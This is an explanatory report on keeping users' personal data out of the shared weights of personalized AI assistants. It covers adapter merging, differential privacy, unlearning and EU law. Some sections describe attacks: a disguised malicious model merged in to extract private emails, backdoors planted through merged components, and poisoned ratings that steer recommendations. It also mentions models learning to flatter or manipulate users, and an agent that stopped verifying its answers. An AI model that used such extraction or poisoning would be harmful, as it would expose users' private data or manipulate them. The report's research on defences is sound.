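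Tan and colleagues say that the method preserves privacy because sharers give consent and can release only a small fraction of their pieces. They argue that composing whole adapters carries a greater risk of leaking data. Releasing less should help, but this argument concerns how much of the adapter a sharer gives away. It doesn't establish what an attacker could recover from the released pieces, each of which still comes from one person's history.

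Per-Pcs also puts sharers at greater risk by deliberately choosing the most active users, since the people who supplied the most data were among the easiest to detect in the user inference experiments. And it doesn't dilute their contributions as averaging does. If Ruth were a sharer and a stranger's history resembled hers, her piece could have most of the weight in the stranger's adapter. The people most likely to receive Ruth's habits would be other joiners, who are also the most likely to recognize her merchant.

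The shared bank that Sui and colleagues propose is less closely tied to individuals. The system trains the bank's 32 factors jointly on many users instead of extracting them from personal adapters, and no factor is meant to represent one person. Each request uses four factors. This design makes Ruth's contribution harder to find, but it also means that nobody can remove it. The eight-number user code protects a newcomer better than it protects the people whose data built the bank. Sui and colleagues say that the shared factors still need privacy safeguards, as do the users' histories and codes.

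### One malicious contributor

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when, unlike in the cases so far, one contributor is dishonest. They took small language models fine-tuned on private text and merged each with an attacker's model, which was built to reveal such data but disguised as an ordinary model for maths, medicine or coding. The attacker then needed to see only the merged model's written replies, as in a normal chat.

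The figures below are the percentages of targeted personal details that each attack recovered for two of the models on a collection of Enron emails.

| Model | Ordinary attack, before merging | Ordinary attack, after merging | Attacker's own prompt, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 17.4% | 10.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 20.3% | 10.3% | 32.0% |

The ordinary attack gave the model the text that came before a personal detail and let it continue. Merging made this attack less successful, as expected if merging weakens what only one contributor's model has memorized. A provider that measured leakage only with this attack would have concluded that the merge had improved privacy. But merging also made the model more prone to disclosing details, and the attacker's prompt recovered more than the ordinary attack ever had. Averaged over all the tests, merging a malicious model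 raised the leakage of personal details by 3.9% and of membership information by 17.4%.

Testing each contribution separately may not catch the problem either. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that planted backdoors in merged models through components that looked harmless on their own. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters trained to work normally alone but fail when rescaled, as happens in averaging. Across eight image-recognition tasks, these adapters averaged 88.1% accuracy by themselves, the same as ordinary ones. Once merged, they could also damage the ordinary adapters combined with them.

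Jang and colleagues intended this to protect people who publish adapters from having them merged without permission. They also tried two earlier protections on adapters. One made the adapter useless, cutting its average accuracy to about 6% or less. The other left accuracy at 84% to 88%, but Jang and colleagues argue that such methods can't be relied on to block merging when the owner releases only an adapter. Even a protection that worked would do little for Ruth, because the provider would be training her adapter and could leave the protection out, and a thief could still run the adapter without merging it.

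A consumer service should be harder to attack than a public hub. Hubs accept files from anyone, whereas a provider would train the adapters itself, so an attacker could influence his own adapter only through his chats and ratings. The provider would still need to limit the size of each adapter's update, since the 1% in the averaging example assumes that all the adapters are about equally strong. It would also have to test the merged model, because some of these faults don't exist before the merge.

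### Merging with differential privacy

A provider could instead train each adapter with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Merging the finished adapters would then cause no further privacy loss, because the privacy guarantee already covers everything the merge uses. But training this way may reduce accuracy a lot.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for eight image-recognition tasks with a privacy limit of ε = 4, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The separate models averaged 79.7% accuracy. Merging them into one model reduced this to 46.0% with plain averaging and 57.5% with TIES-Merging, the best of six methods. Scores fell less for language models, from 80.6 to between 71.6 and 74.7 on a standard set of language tasks.

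They explain the drop with an approximation for the extra loss that merging causes on each task:

extra loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

The distance is how far the merge moves the weights from the values that suited that task, and the curvature is how sharply the loss rises around those values. Doubling the distance quadruples the extra loss. Differential privacy increased both the distance and the curvature in these experiments, leaving the models further from their common starting point and more sensitive to changes in their weights.

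The proposed remedy, DP-Merging, changes the private training in two ways. It favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, which lowers the curvature, and it pulls each model back towards the starting point, which shortens the distance. The best merged result rose from 57.5% to 62.1% on the image tasks and from 74.7 to 77.0 on the language tasks. The improvement is consistent, but on images it recovers only about a fifth of the gap.

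Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because merging eight models usually lowers accuracy somewhat anyway. The main comparisons don't include a merge without differential privacy, so the results at different privacy limits are more informative. With TIES-Merging, tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 46.1% on images and from 76.3 to 64.6 on language. Some of that loss presumably comes from the separate models getting worse before the merge.

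The guarantee also protects single examples, which is the wrong unit for Ruth. It assumes that no example appears in more than one contributor's data, which would be false if Ruth and her apprentice both uploaded the same rota. More importantly, her whole adapter comes from her own history. Protecting each example separately could hide one message about her epilepsy, but it would protect her much less if she mentioned it every week, and it would hardly hide a taste for bluntness that runs through everything she writes. To hide the repeated mentions or the taste for bluntness, the guarantee would have to cover her entire adapter.

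## Keeping personal state out of the shared weights

The provider can freeze the shared weights, never train them on Ruth's material, and keep everything it learns about her in per-user state. This avoids the hard problem of hiding her whole adapter inside a merge.

This gives a guarantee that none of the other controls can match. When a stranger asks a question x, the chance of each possible answer y is

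p(y | W, s, x)

where W is the shared weights and s is the stranger's own stored state. If neither depends on Ruth's data, she could complain about padding every day for ten years and this probability would stay exactly the same. Differential privacy only limits how far it can move. Separation is also easier to audit, because an auditor can check what went into the training run without searching the model's answers for traces of her.

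The guarantee covers Ruth's material but not everything about her. If her apprentice tells the assistant about her seizures and the provider trains on his chats, her diagnosis can still reach the shared weights. Her ratings can also slightly influence which version of the model the provider releases if it uses them in an A/B test.

### Four designs

| Design | What the system keeps for Ruth | Where | How to delete it |
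|---|---|---|---|
| Memories in the prompt | Notes and past chats, as text | Provider's servers | Erase every copy of the text |
| Separate adapter | About 4.19 million numbers | Usually the provider's servers | Delete the file |
| User code over shared parts | Eight numbers, plus her history | Provider's servers | Erase the code and the history |
| Learning on her device | An adapter and her training examples | Her own computer | Delete the files there |

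Only the notes are in a form that Ruth could read and correct. Loomba and Leong describe a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, after which the system wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. European law gives people a right to have such errors corrected. If the error is in a note, correcting it means editing one line, but an adapter that had learned the same error would have no line to edit.

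The notes take little space, since 20,000 tokens of history is perhaps 80 kilobytes of text. But the model has to process them before it can answer, and a provider can avoid repeating that processing by caching the results. Xie and colleagues found that the cache for a history of this length exceeds a gigabyte per user, or more than 50 kilobytes per token.

With an adapter, the model no longer needs the user's history in its prompt, but updating the adapter takes a lot of computation. At 20,000 tokens, retraining a personal adapter took over 100 times as much computation as the method Xie and colleagues propose, which processes only the new messages and stores a fixed 8.7 megabytes per user.

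The user code seems to need the least storage of all. Sui and colleagues calculate that 1,024 users would need 151.2 megabytes in total, including the shared parts, compared with 8.60 gigabytes for private adapters. Their design already takes less space at 17 users. However, the system also uses each person's history to choose which shared parts to apply, and this choice affects accuracy far more than the code does. In movie tagging, removing the code lowered accuracy only from 64.5% to 63.4%. Removing the code and also choosing among random parts lowered it to 49.7%, close to the 47.0% without any personalization. A deletion tool that erased Ruth's eight-number code but kept her history would therefore leave most of her personalization in place.

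### Quality in context and in weights

If separation made assistants much worse, providers would have a strong reason to train on everything. The results so far suggest that it doesn't. Sui and colleagues compared the main designs on the same seven-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Movie tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
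| Retrieved history in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| User code over shared parts | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

The adapter does better than retrieved history on two tasks and worse on the third. When Tan and colleagues tested movie tagging on the same base model, retrieved history did slightly better than the adapter, so the details of each system probably matter as much as whether personal information is stored in the prompt or the weights.

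*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using agents. The researchers gave the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B a stream of related tasks, such as fixing issues in one code repository or repairing queries for one database. They used 109 tasks across four settings. The agent could learn from its earlier attempts by keeping them in the prompt, by updating its weights through reinforcement learning, or by doing both. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it.

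| | Without earlier attempts in the prompt | With earlier attempts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Updated weights | 37.0% | 51.6% |

The prompt alone added 20.6 points and the weight updates alone added 8.2. Combining the updates with the best prompt method added another 2.2 points, which could be chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Under a different rule for which attempts to keep, though, the updates added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 streams of tasks. The training method also mattered. SDPO, the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from users' replies, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no learning.

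In the database tasks, relying on the prompt led the agent to increasingly submit answers without first running a query to check them, apparently because its earlier attempts made the database look familiar. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

The study used tasks with an automatic grader, and no such grader exists for Ruth's taste in prose, so the percentages may not carry over to personalization. But the study updated only a LoRA adapter on a frozen base, so even the best result needed no change to the weights that other users share.

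### Learning on the user's own device

Ruth could also do all of this on the computer in her workshop. The provider would send her a frozen model, and the computer would train and store the adapter, so her chats would never have to leave it.

The obstacle is hardware. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions and trains adapters on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 13.5 gigabytes, and the conversation, the adapters and the training calculations have to fit in the rest. The system gives the user's questions priority and splits training into short steps so that it can pause between them. Compared with handling jobs in order of arrival, this cut the longest waits (the 95th percentile) by a factor of 3.1 while the system completed 34 adapter updates. Peak memory use was between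 21.6 and 23.5 gigabytes, which left little to spare, and most people don't own a card with this much memory.

*PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) personalized a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, using ten examples per user. A separate network generates a starting adapter from a written description of the task, and the user's examples then refine it. This method averaged 0.378 over six tasks, compared with 0.355 for a conventional private adapter given ten examples from the user and 50 from the task. The conventional adapter did better at writing titles and paraphrasing tweets.

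Park and colleagues' method personalizes the model without using other users' data, but their description of it as free of privacy issues by design goes too far. The finished adapter still contains what it learned from Ruth, and anyone who steals her computer can load it.

### How separation fails

Suppose the provider bars memories and adapters from shared training but still allows chats. Ruth asks where to buy oak, the system loads the note about her merchant, and the assistant names the firm. The name is now in a chat that the provider may train on. Removing the note from the training example would make matters worse, because to reproduce the answer the model would then have to memorize the name, like the codes in OpenAI's canary experiments.

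If Ruth has an adapter, there is no note to remove, because her habits are in the wording of the answers. Reused answers also carried mentions of goblins from one OpenAI model into the next. To keep her habits out of the shared weights, the provider would have to record which personal state was active for every answer and exclude any answer produced with personal state from shared training. That would remove a lot of training data, since the people who use an assistant most are also likely to have the most personal state.

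The shared parts also have to be trained on some people's data, and those people don't get the full guarantee. A provider that updates the shared parts every year might well train next year's version on data from people whose personal state it kept separate this year.

Separation can also fail while the model is running, even if the shared weights contain no personal state. To save time, serving software keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. This is safe as long as the weights stay the same. Liu and colleagues show that it causes errors with adapters that keep changing, because the software mixes results computed with an old version into the new version's answer without signaling a problem.

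The same fault would be more serious in a service with many users. Everyone's conversation may start with the same system prompt, so software that compared only the text could answer a stranger using results computed with Ruth's adapter. Her adapter would then affect his answer, even though the system had never loaded her file into his session. LOCAL prevents this by reusing a result only if the text, the context it belongs to, the adapter and the adapter's version all match. Discarding old results after every update would slow the system down, so LOCAL recomputes the most frequently used ones in the background.

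### Deleting a person

When Ruth closes her account, the provider can delete her adapter and restore the model to exactly W, without having to estimate how much of her influence on the weights remains. The provider also has to clear cached results and backups. The deletion is complete only if her adapter was never used in a merge or to generate answers for shared training.

Shared weights are much harder to clean. The exact remedy is to train the model again without Ruth's data, which for a large model is far too expensive to do whenever somebody leaves. SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) reduces the cost by planning for deletion in advance:

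1. The developer divides the users into groups, with all of each person's data in one group.
2. It trains a separate model on each group, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each slice.
3. It combines the models' predictions to produce an answer.
4. When someone leaves, it returns to the last checkpoint before that person's slice and repeats the training from there.

If there are 20 groups of ten slices each and Ruth's data is in the seventh slice of her group, the developer repeats training on that group's last four slices without her data. That is 4/10 of one group's training, or 2% of the total.

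The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 60 people in random groups ask for deletion in the same month, their requests would be expected to affect 1 − (19/20)⁶⁰, or about 95%, of the groups. A developer with millions of users would have to retrain nearly everything each time. Running 20 models for every answer would also be very expensive, and each model would have learned from only a twentieth of the data. The developer could reduce the cost by training 20 adapters on one frozen base, but it would still need to know which examples were Ruth's, which is difficult once the account links are gone.

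### Approximate unlearning

The cheaper alternative is to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if Ruth's data had never been there. A simple version continues training with the loss

loss = −L(Ruth's examples) + λ · L(other examples)

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ controls how strongly the second term protects everything else the model knows. Lowering this loss makes her examples less probable and keeps the others about as probable as before.

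A basic test of unlearning is to prompt the model for the deleted text, and a stricter one is to run a membership attack. The best standard for comparison is a model retrained without Ruth's data, but retraining is practical only for small models. Suppose a model that never saw Ruth's chats gives "epilepsy" a 1% chance of completing a sentence about a joiner's health, and the trained model gives it 40%. Unlearning should bring this back to about 1%. If the chance falls to 0.0001%, it is so far below the 1% baseline that it suggests somebody had the word removed.

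A model can pass the basic test and still contain the information. Rewording the question may reveal it. A little further training on related material may also reveal it if unlearning has only weakened the link between a question and the stored fact.

Even compressing the model can undo unlearning. Developers often round weights to save memory. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the developer then rounds to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.4, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning.

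In tests by Szep and colleagues, unlearning worked much better on hospital records than on financial documents, so a developer can't assume that a method that works on one kind of private text will work on another.

Habits pose a different problem because there is no sentence to suppress. If thousands of other users also like blunt answers, a model retrained without Ruth's data would still be blunt. Deleting her data should remove only her contribution, so a blunt answer to a stranger doesn't show whether the deletion worked.

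### When weights count as personal data

Whether Ruth can demand any of this in Europe depends partly on whether the trained model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this question in December 2024 at Ireland's request. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

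A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every individual, given all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a low average leak rate would not be enough if Ruth's unusual details were easy to recover. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so a developer can't rely only on the limits of its chat window.

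According to the opinion, a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice can't be anonymous. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained to write like Ruth is almost certainly personal data. This is much less of a problem than personal data in the shared weights, because the provider can delete the adapter.

The opinion also considers models that a company trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the breach may make its later use unlawful, and regulators decide this case by case. The EDPB expects another company that deploys the model to have checked how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, so the breach should not affect that use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and the membership and extraction attacks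 are the natural way to test such claims.

The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and rejected a narrower one from the European Commission. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article that would expressly let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object.

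The rule for sensitive data such as health information matters most for Ruth. Training data could include such information only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the information out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Suppressing her diagnosis could then be lawful even if it stayed in the weights, so the weaknesses of approximate unlearning would be a legal problem as well as a technical one. If a memory feature deliberately recorded her epilepsy, that data might not count as incidental.

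The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the position as simplification, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sees it as weakening data protection. The position is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow.

Regulators are also revising what "anonymous" means. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on what each could reasonably use to identify someone. A set of weights might then be personal data for the provider that holds Ruth's chats but anonymous for a company that only runs the model.

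Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, has begun to look at personalization in particular. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the commission had been in contact with several of these companies in the preceding weeks about AI agents, other personalized tools and related model training.

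## Limiting one user's influence on a shared update

A provider that trains the shared weights on users' data can still limit how much any one person changes them. The strictest way is *user-level differential privacy*. Because it is a property of the training procedure, it holds whatever a user's data contains, and nobody has to decide in advance which parts are sensitive.

Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that D′ leaves out everything Ruth contributed, including every chat, memory and rating. Training is partly random, so either dataset could produce many different models. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ) differential privacy if

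Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible finished models. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, and for every user.

The privacy budget ε limits how much Ruth's data can raise the probability of any outcome. The limit is a factor of about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The second number, δ, adds a small allowance to this limit. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people or records.

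### Twenty messages from one person

Most research on private language models protects individual records, which can be as small as one message. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise protects single prompts in reward-driven training. This would be enough if each person supplied only one record, but one person may supply many.

Suppose Ruth supplies 20 messages and the guarantee is ε = 1 for each. Removing her means removing all 20, and each removal can multiply a probability by e. Under the general rule, called group privacy, ε becomes kε for a person with k records, so Ruth's ε is 20, which is almost no guarantee at all. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, a result with a one-in-a-billion chance without her messages could have an almost 50% chance with them. The same rule multiplies δ by (e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 282 million here, so even a δ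 of one in a billion grows to 0.28.

The rule covers the worst case for any private procedure, and the usual training algorithm does better. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) calculates the exact privacy loss for that algorithm. In the settings it plots, ε grows almost in proportion to the number of records per person, whereas under the general rule it grows exponentially with δ held fixed. But people who supply more data still get less protection.

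Kandpal and colleagues tested their user inference attack on a model fine-tuned on the Enron emails with per-record protection, using ε = 2 for each email. The median sender had 279 emails. The protection lowered the attack's AUC from 88.1% to 64.7%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the training data, it identified 8.8% of the people in it, compared with 4.4% without the protection. The dataset has so few senders that this difference is probably about three people, but the protection certainly didn't improve the result at this setting.

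### One training step

The usual method for protecting whole users is a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Chua and colleagues call it user-wise DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of n users.
2. For each user, take several of their records and average the gradients, which gives one proposed correction to the weights per person.
3. If that correction is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
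4. Add up the clipped corrections, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by n.
5. Change the weights by a small multiple of the result.

In symbols, if gᵢ is user i's average gradient, steps 3 and 4 are

ĝᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

g̃ = (1/n) · (ĝ₁ + … + ĝₙ + noise)

where the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σC. The multiplier σ sets the strength of the protection.

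In a batch of 10,000 users, with C = 1 and σ = 1, the system shrinks Ruth's gradient from a length of 5 to 1. It then divides by 10,000, so she can move the average by at most 0.0001. The noise in any one direction also has a standard deviation of 0.0001, so her largest possible effect is about the size of the noise. The timber merchant's 1,000 ratings have no more influence, because the system averages them before clipping. But if 6,000 people in the batch all push fully towards blunter answers, they move the average by 0.6, which is 6,000 times the noise.

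The system averages each user's records before clipping because clipping each record separately, as ordinary DP-SGD does, could let a person with 20 records in the batch shift the update 20 times as far as a person with one.

The privacy loss adds up over thousands of steps. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the number of steps, the share of users in each batch, and σ. Choosing batches at random lowers the total because an outsider can't tell which steps used Ruth's data.

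Privacy loss also accumulates over successive releases. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the basic rule that the privacy budgets of separate analyses of the same data add up. Twelve monthly updates at ε = 1 could therefore add up to a privacy loss of ε = 12 for Ruth over a year. A provider that updated its model every five hours, as Cursor does, would release about 1,750 versions a year. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but a provider would still need to set a budget for the whole year, not only for each update.

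### The cost in quality

Noise does more damage in larger models. In the example, it adds only 0.0001 to each weight, but its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The total is about 0.2 for a personal-sized adapter with 4.19 million weights and about 8.4 for all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, while the users' average correction can never be longer than 1.

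This is one reason to train an adapter instead of the full model. Zheng and colleagues go further and add noise only within a small set of directions, which they find with a short private training run. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, but their guarantee covers only single records.

More users also help. With 100,000 people in each batch instead of 10,000, the same noise is ten times smaller relative to the average. A consumer assistant with hundreds of millions of users is therefore much better placed to use this method than a hospital, if its developer can pay for the computation.

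Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect all of a user's records together while fine-tuning GPT-2, an old model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA. The first was user-wise DP-SGD. The second capped the number of records per person in advance, then ran ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to protect all of each person's remaining records.

The experiments used about 240,000 Enron emails, treating each sender as a user, and 9,600 records from a collection of book summaries, treating each book as a user. The number of emails per sender varied widely, with a median of two and a maximum of 5,049.

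The table gives the perplexity results for user-wise DP-SGD. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Privacy budget | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.08 | 27.43 |
| ε = 1 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| ε = 3 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| ε = 8 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | 18.64 | 24.12 |

The loss is severe on the emails. At ε = 1, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 5.4% to 3.0%, and raising ε to 8 reverses only a third of the increase in perplexity. The loss is much smaller on the book summaries. The capping method did slightly worse in nearly every test, by at most 0.2, but it needs fewer changes to existing training software.

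Theorists have designed algorithms that need less noise when users' gradients agree closely. Chua and colleagues checked whether one of these would help, which required most gradients to lie within about a tenth of the clipping length of each other. In these datasets the gradients were about a full clipping length apart, so real people's emails differ too much for this method to work.

### Larger datasets

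Charles and colleagues, also at Google, ran a similar comparison with a 350-million-parameter model and far more data. One dataset had 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other had 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, and each website counted as one user.

Choosing batches by user did at least as well as choosing them by record in every Stack Overflow test and in many of the news tests. Both methods of private training produced better models than no fine-tuning. Spreading the computation over more users also improved the results. Taking 64 examples from each of 4,096 users worked better than taking 256 from each of 1,000, for about the same amount of computation.

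Google's two accounts of this research disagree about how well choosing by user works when privacy is strict. The 2024 paper finds that this is where it has its greatest advantage over choosing by record. A later blog post, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), names strict privacy as an exception where choosing by record can do better, at least on the news data. Given this disagreement, a developer would have to test both methods.

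Charles and colleagues calculated the privacy figure ε for the news data as if it contained ten times as many websites as it did. For both datasets, they shuffled the data and went through it in order, but the calculation assumed a fresh random batch at each step. They warn that shuffling can give weaker privacy than calculated, and that nobody should report guarantees for sensitive data on this basis.

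Differential privacy may also harm a model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles on the same topics and checked the individual claims. For articles about AI products that GPT-J had never seen, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the model apparently learned nothing about these products at ε = 8. On the science articles, the privately trained models often had better perplexity than the ordinarily fine-tuned one but made more factual errors.

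Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. This requirement protects Ruth, whose epilepsy is a rare fact, but it applies equally to rare facts that everyone would like the assistant to know. The model also made things up about what it had failed to learn.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much performance a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens of mostly public text, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. According to the paper, VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

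*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that these defenses protect against the wrong attacker. DP-SGD hides a person's data even from someone who has the model's weights, but a stranger using an assistant sees only its answers. For a closed product, the provider may be using more protection than it needs. But weights can be stolen, and a company may later decide to release them. Either would defeat a protection that relied on outsiders seeing only the answers.

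### Attacks on privately trained models

In practice, private training often blocks attacks even when the formal guarantee is very weak. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) planted copies of a sentence containing a secret code, which made up 0.25% of the training examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 could output the code in full. Private training greatly reduced the code's exposure, even at ε = 50. Because a budget of 50 allows Ruth's data to multiply a probability by about 5 × 10²¹, the guarantee is too weak to explain this protection, which came from the effect of the noise and clipping on this particular secret.

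Du and colleagues also ran a membership attack on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The AUC was as high as 0.978 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.58 after private training. Tightening the privacy budget further made little difference. They suggest that either the noise had already destroyed the signal the attack relied on, or the attack was too weak to find what remained. They note that even at ε = 1 the guarantee allows an attack to be right up to 73% of the time, which is more than current attacks achieve.

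The evidence on model size conflicts. Du and colleagues found less exposure in the larger GPT-2 when both models had the same budget. In the hospital experiments by Szep and colleagues, private training cut the number of names recovered from the one-billion-parameter model by two thirds in a single run. It didn't reduce the number recovered from the eight-billion-parameter model, which was 48 after ordinary training and 50 after private training. The planted code in the GPT-2 experiments was a sentence the model had to learn to write, while the patients' names appeared only in the prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

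Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by prompting it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checking whether it reproduced the text that followed. Google detected no memorization, exact or approximate, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

All these experiments protected single records or sequences. Szep and colleagues couldn't test user-level privacy because their data wasn't grouped by patient. The main evidence that whole users are protected is therefore the proof, which applies only if the software samples, clips and adds noise exactly as the proof assumes.

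### The merchant's ratings

The guarantee covers any outcome, so it limits planted behaviour as well as leaked facts. Suppose a stranger asks the assistant where to buy oak, and without the merchant's ratings there is a 1% chance that it will recommend his firm first. His ratings can affect the answer only through the trained weights, so the guarantee also limits how much they can change that chance.

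| Privacy budget | Highest possible chance with his ratings, plus δ |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 1.6% |
| ε = 1 | 2.7% |
| ε = 3 | 20% |
| ε = 8 | over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the limit is e × 1%, or about 2.7%, no matter how many answers the merchant rates or how he writes his prompts. If all 200 planted ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* had come from one account, the same limit would have covered them together. At ε = 8, the budget that gave the best private results in the Google comparison, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The merchant would probably still fail, because a clipped push of 0.0001 is small at any budget, but the guarantee would no longer ensure that.

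He can also open more accounts. The training system treats each account as a separate person, so under group privacy the limit on his influence loosens with each account he adds. With three accounts at ε = 1 his combined budget is 3, and with eight it is 8. These are worst cases, and eight accounts in a batch of 10,000 can move the average by only 0.0008. With 500 accounts he could move it by 0.05, which is 500 times the noise in that direction. The protection from user-level privacy therefore depends on how well the provider checks who is opening accounts.

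Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning habits that many people reward. Chua and colleagues note that a private model can still learn what is common across the dataset, which is the purpose of training it. If most users like flattery, removing any one of them hardly changes the result, and the model can learn to flatter even when ε is low. In the simulated therapy conversations, just 2% of users were enough to teach a model to manipulate people like them. In a batch of 10,000, that is 200 people, and if their gradients point in the same direction, their sum can be 200 times as large as the noise.

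The same applies to facts that several people know. If Ruth, her sister and her apprentice all mention her epilepsy, hiding it means hiding three users' data, so the privacy budget for that fact is three times the budget for one person.

### Caps and duplicates

Capping the number of chats or ratings counted from each account is much less demanding than differential privacy. In the example of the merchant who gave 1,000 ratings while 500 customers gave one each, a cap of five would cut the merchant's share of the counted ratings from two thirds to about 1% (5 of 505).

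Caps also make people harder to detect, and a limit of five documents per user almost defeated the user inference attack. But caps discard data. Ganesh and Charles recommend capping at the median number of examples per user when batches are chosen by record. For the Enron emails, that cap would keep at most two from each sender and discard most of the collection.

A cap alone does not guarantee privacy, because one of Ruth's five remaining messages could be the one about her epilepsy. A cap also requires the developer to know which records came from the same person. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it trains on feedback, which protects users' privacy from its own staff but also prevents anyone from counting how many ratings came from the merchant. A developer can avoid this conflict by applying the cap before removing the IDs, or by replacing each ID with a random number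 that stays the same for all of that person's records.

Removing duplicates helps less. In the news data, 11% of articles were exact copies of another article from the same site, and removing them lowered the attack's AUC from 65.7% to 59.1%. But the attack reached 88% on the Enron emails, which had no duplicates left. A merchant who knew about the filter would evade it by wording each prompt differently.

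Clipping without noise did not stop user inference, and gradient measurements by Kandpal and colleagues explain why. Gradients from users with a telltale phrase in every document were about as large as anyone else's, so clipping shrank them no more than the rest. Clipping limits how much one user can change the update, but noise is needed to hide whether that user contributed at all.

### Filters

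Filtering removes personal details from the text before training, so it can be combined with any of these measures. Google combined it with differential privacy for VaultGemma, using the same filters as for its Gemma 2 models to remove "certain personal information or other sensitive data". Unlike differential privacy, a filter that recognizes a diagnosis can remove it from every user's chats, including those of Ruth's sister and apprentice.

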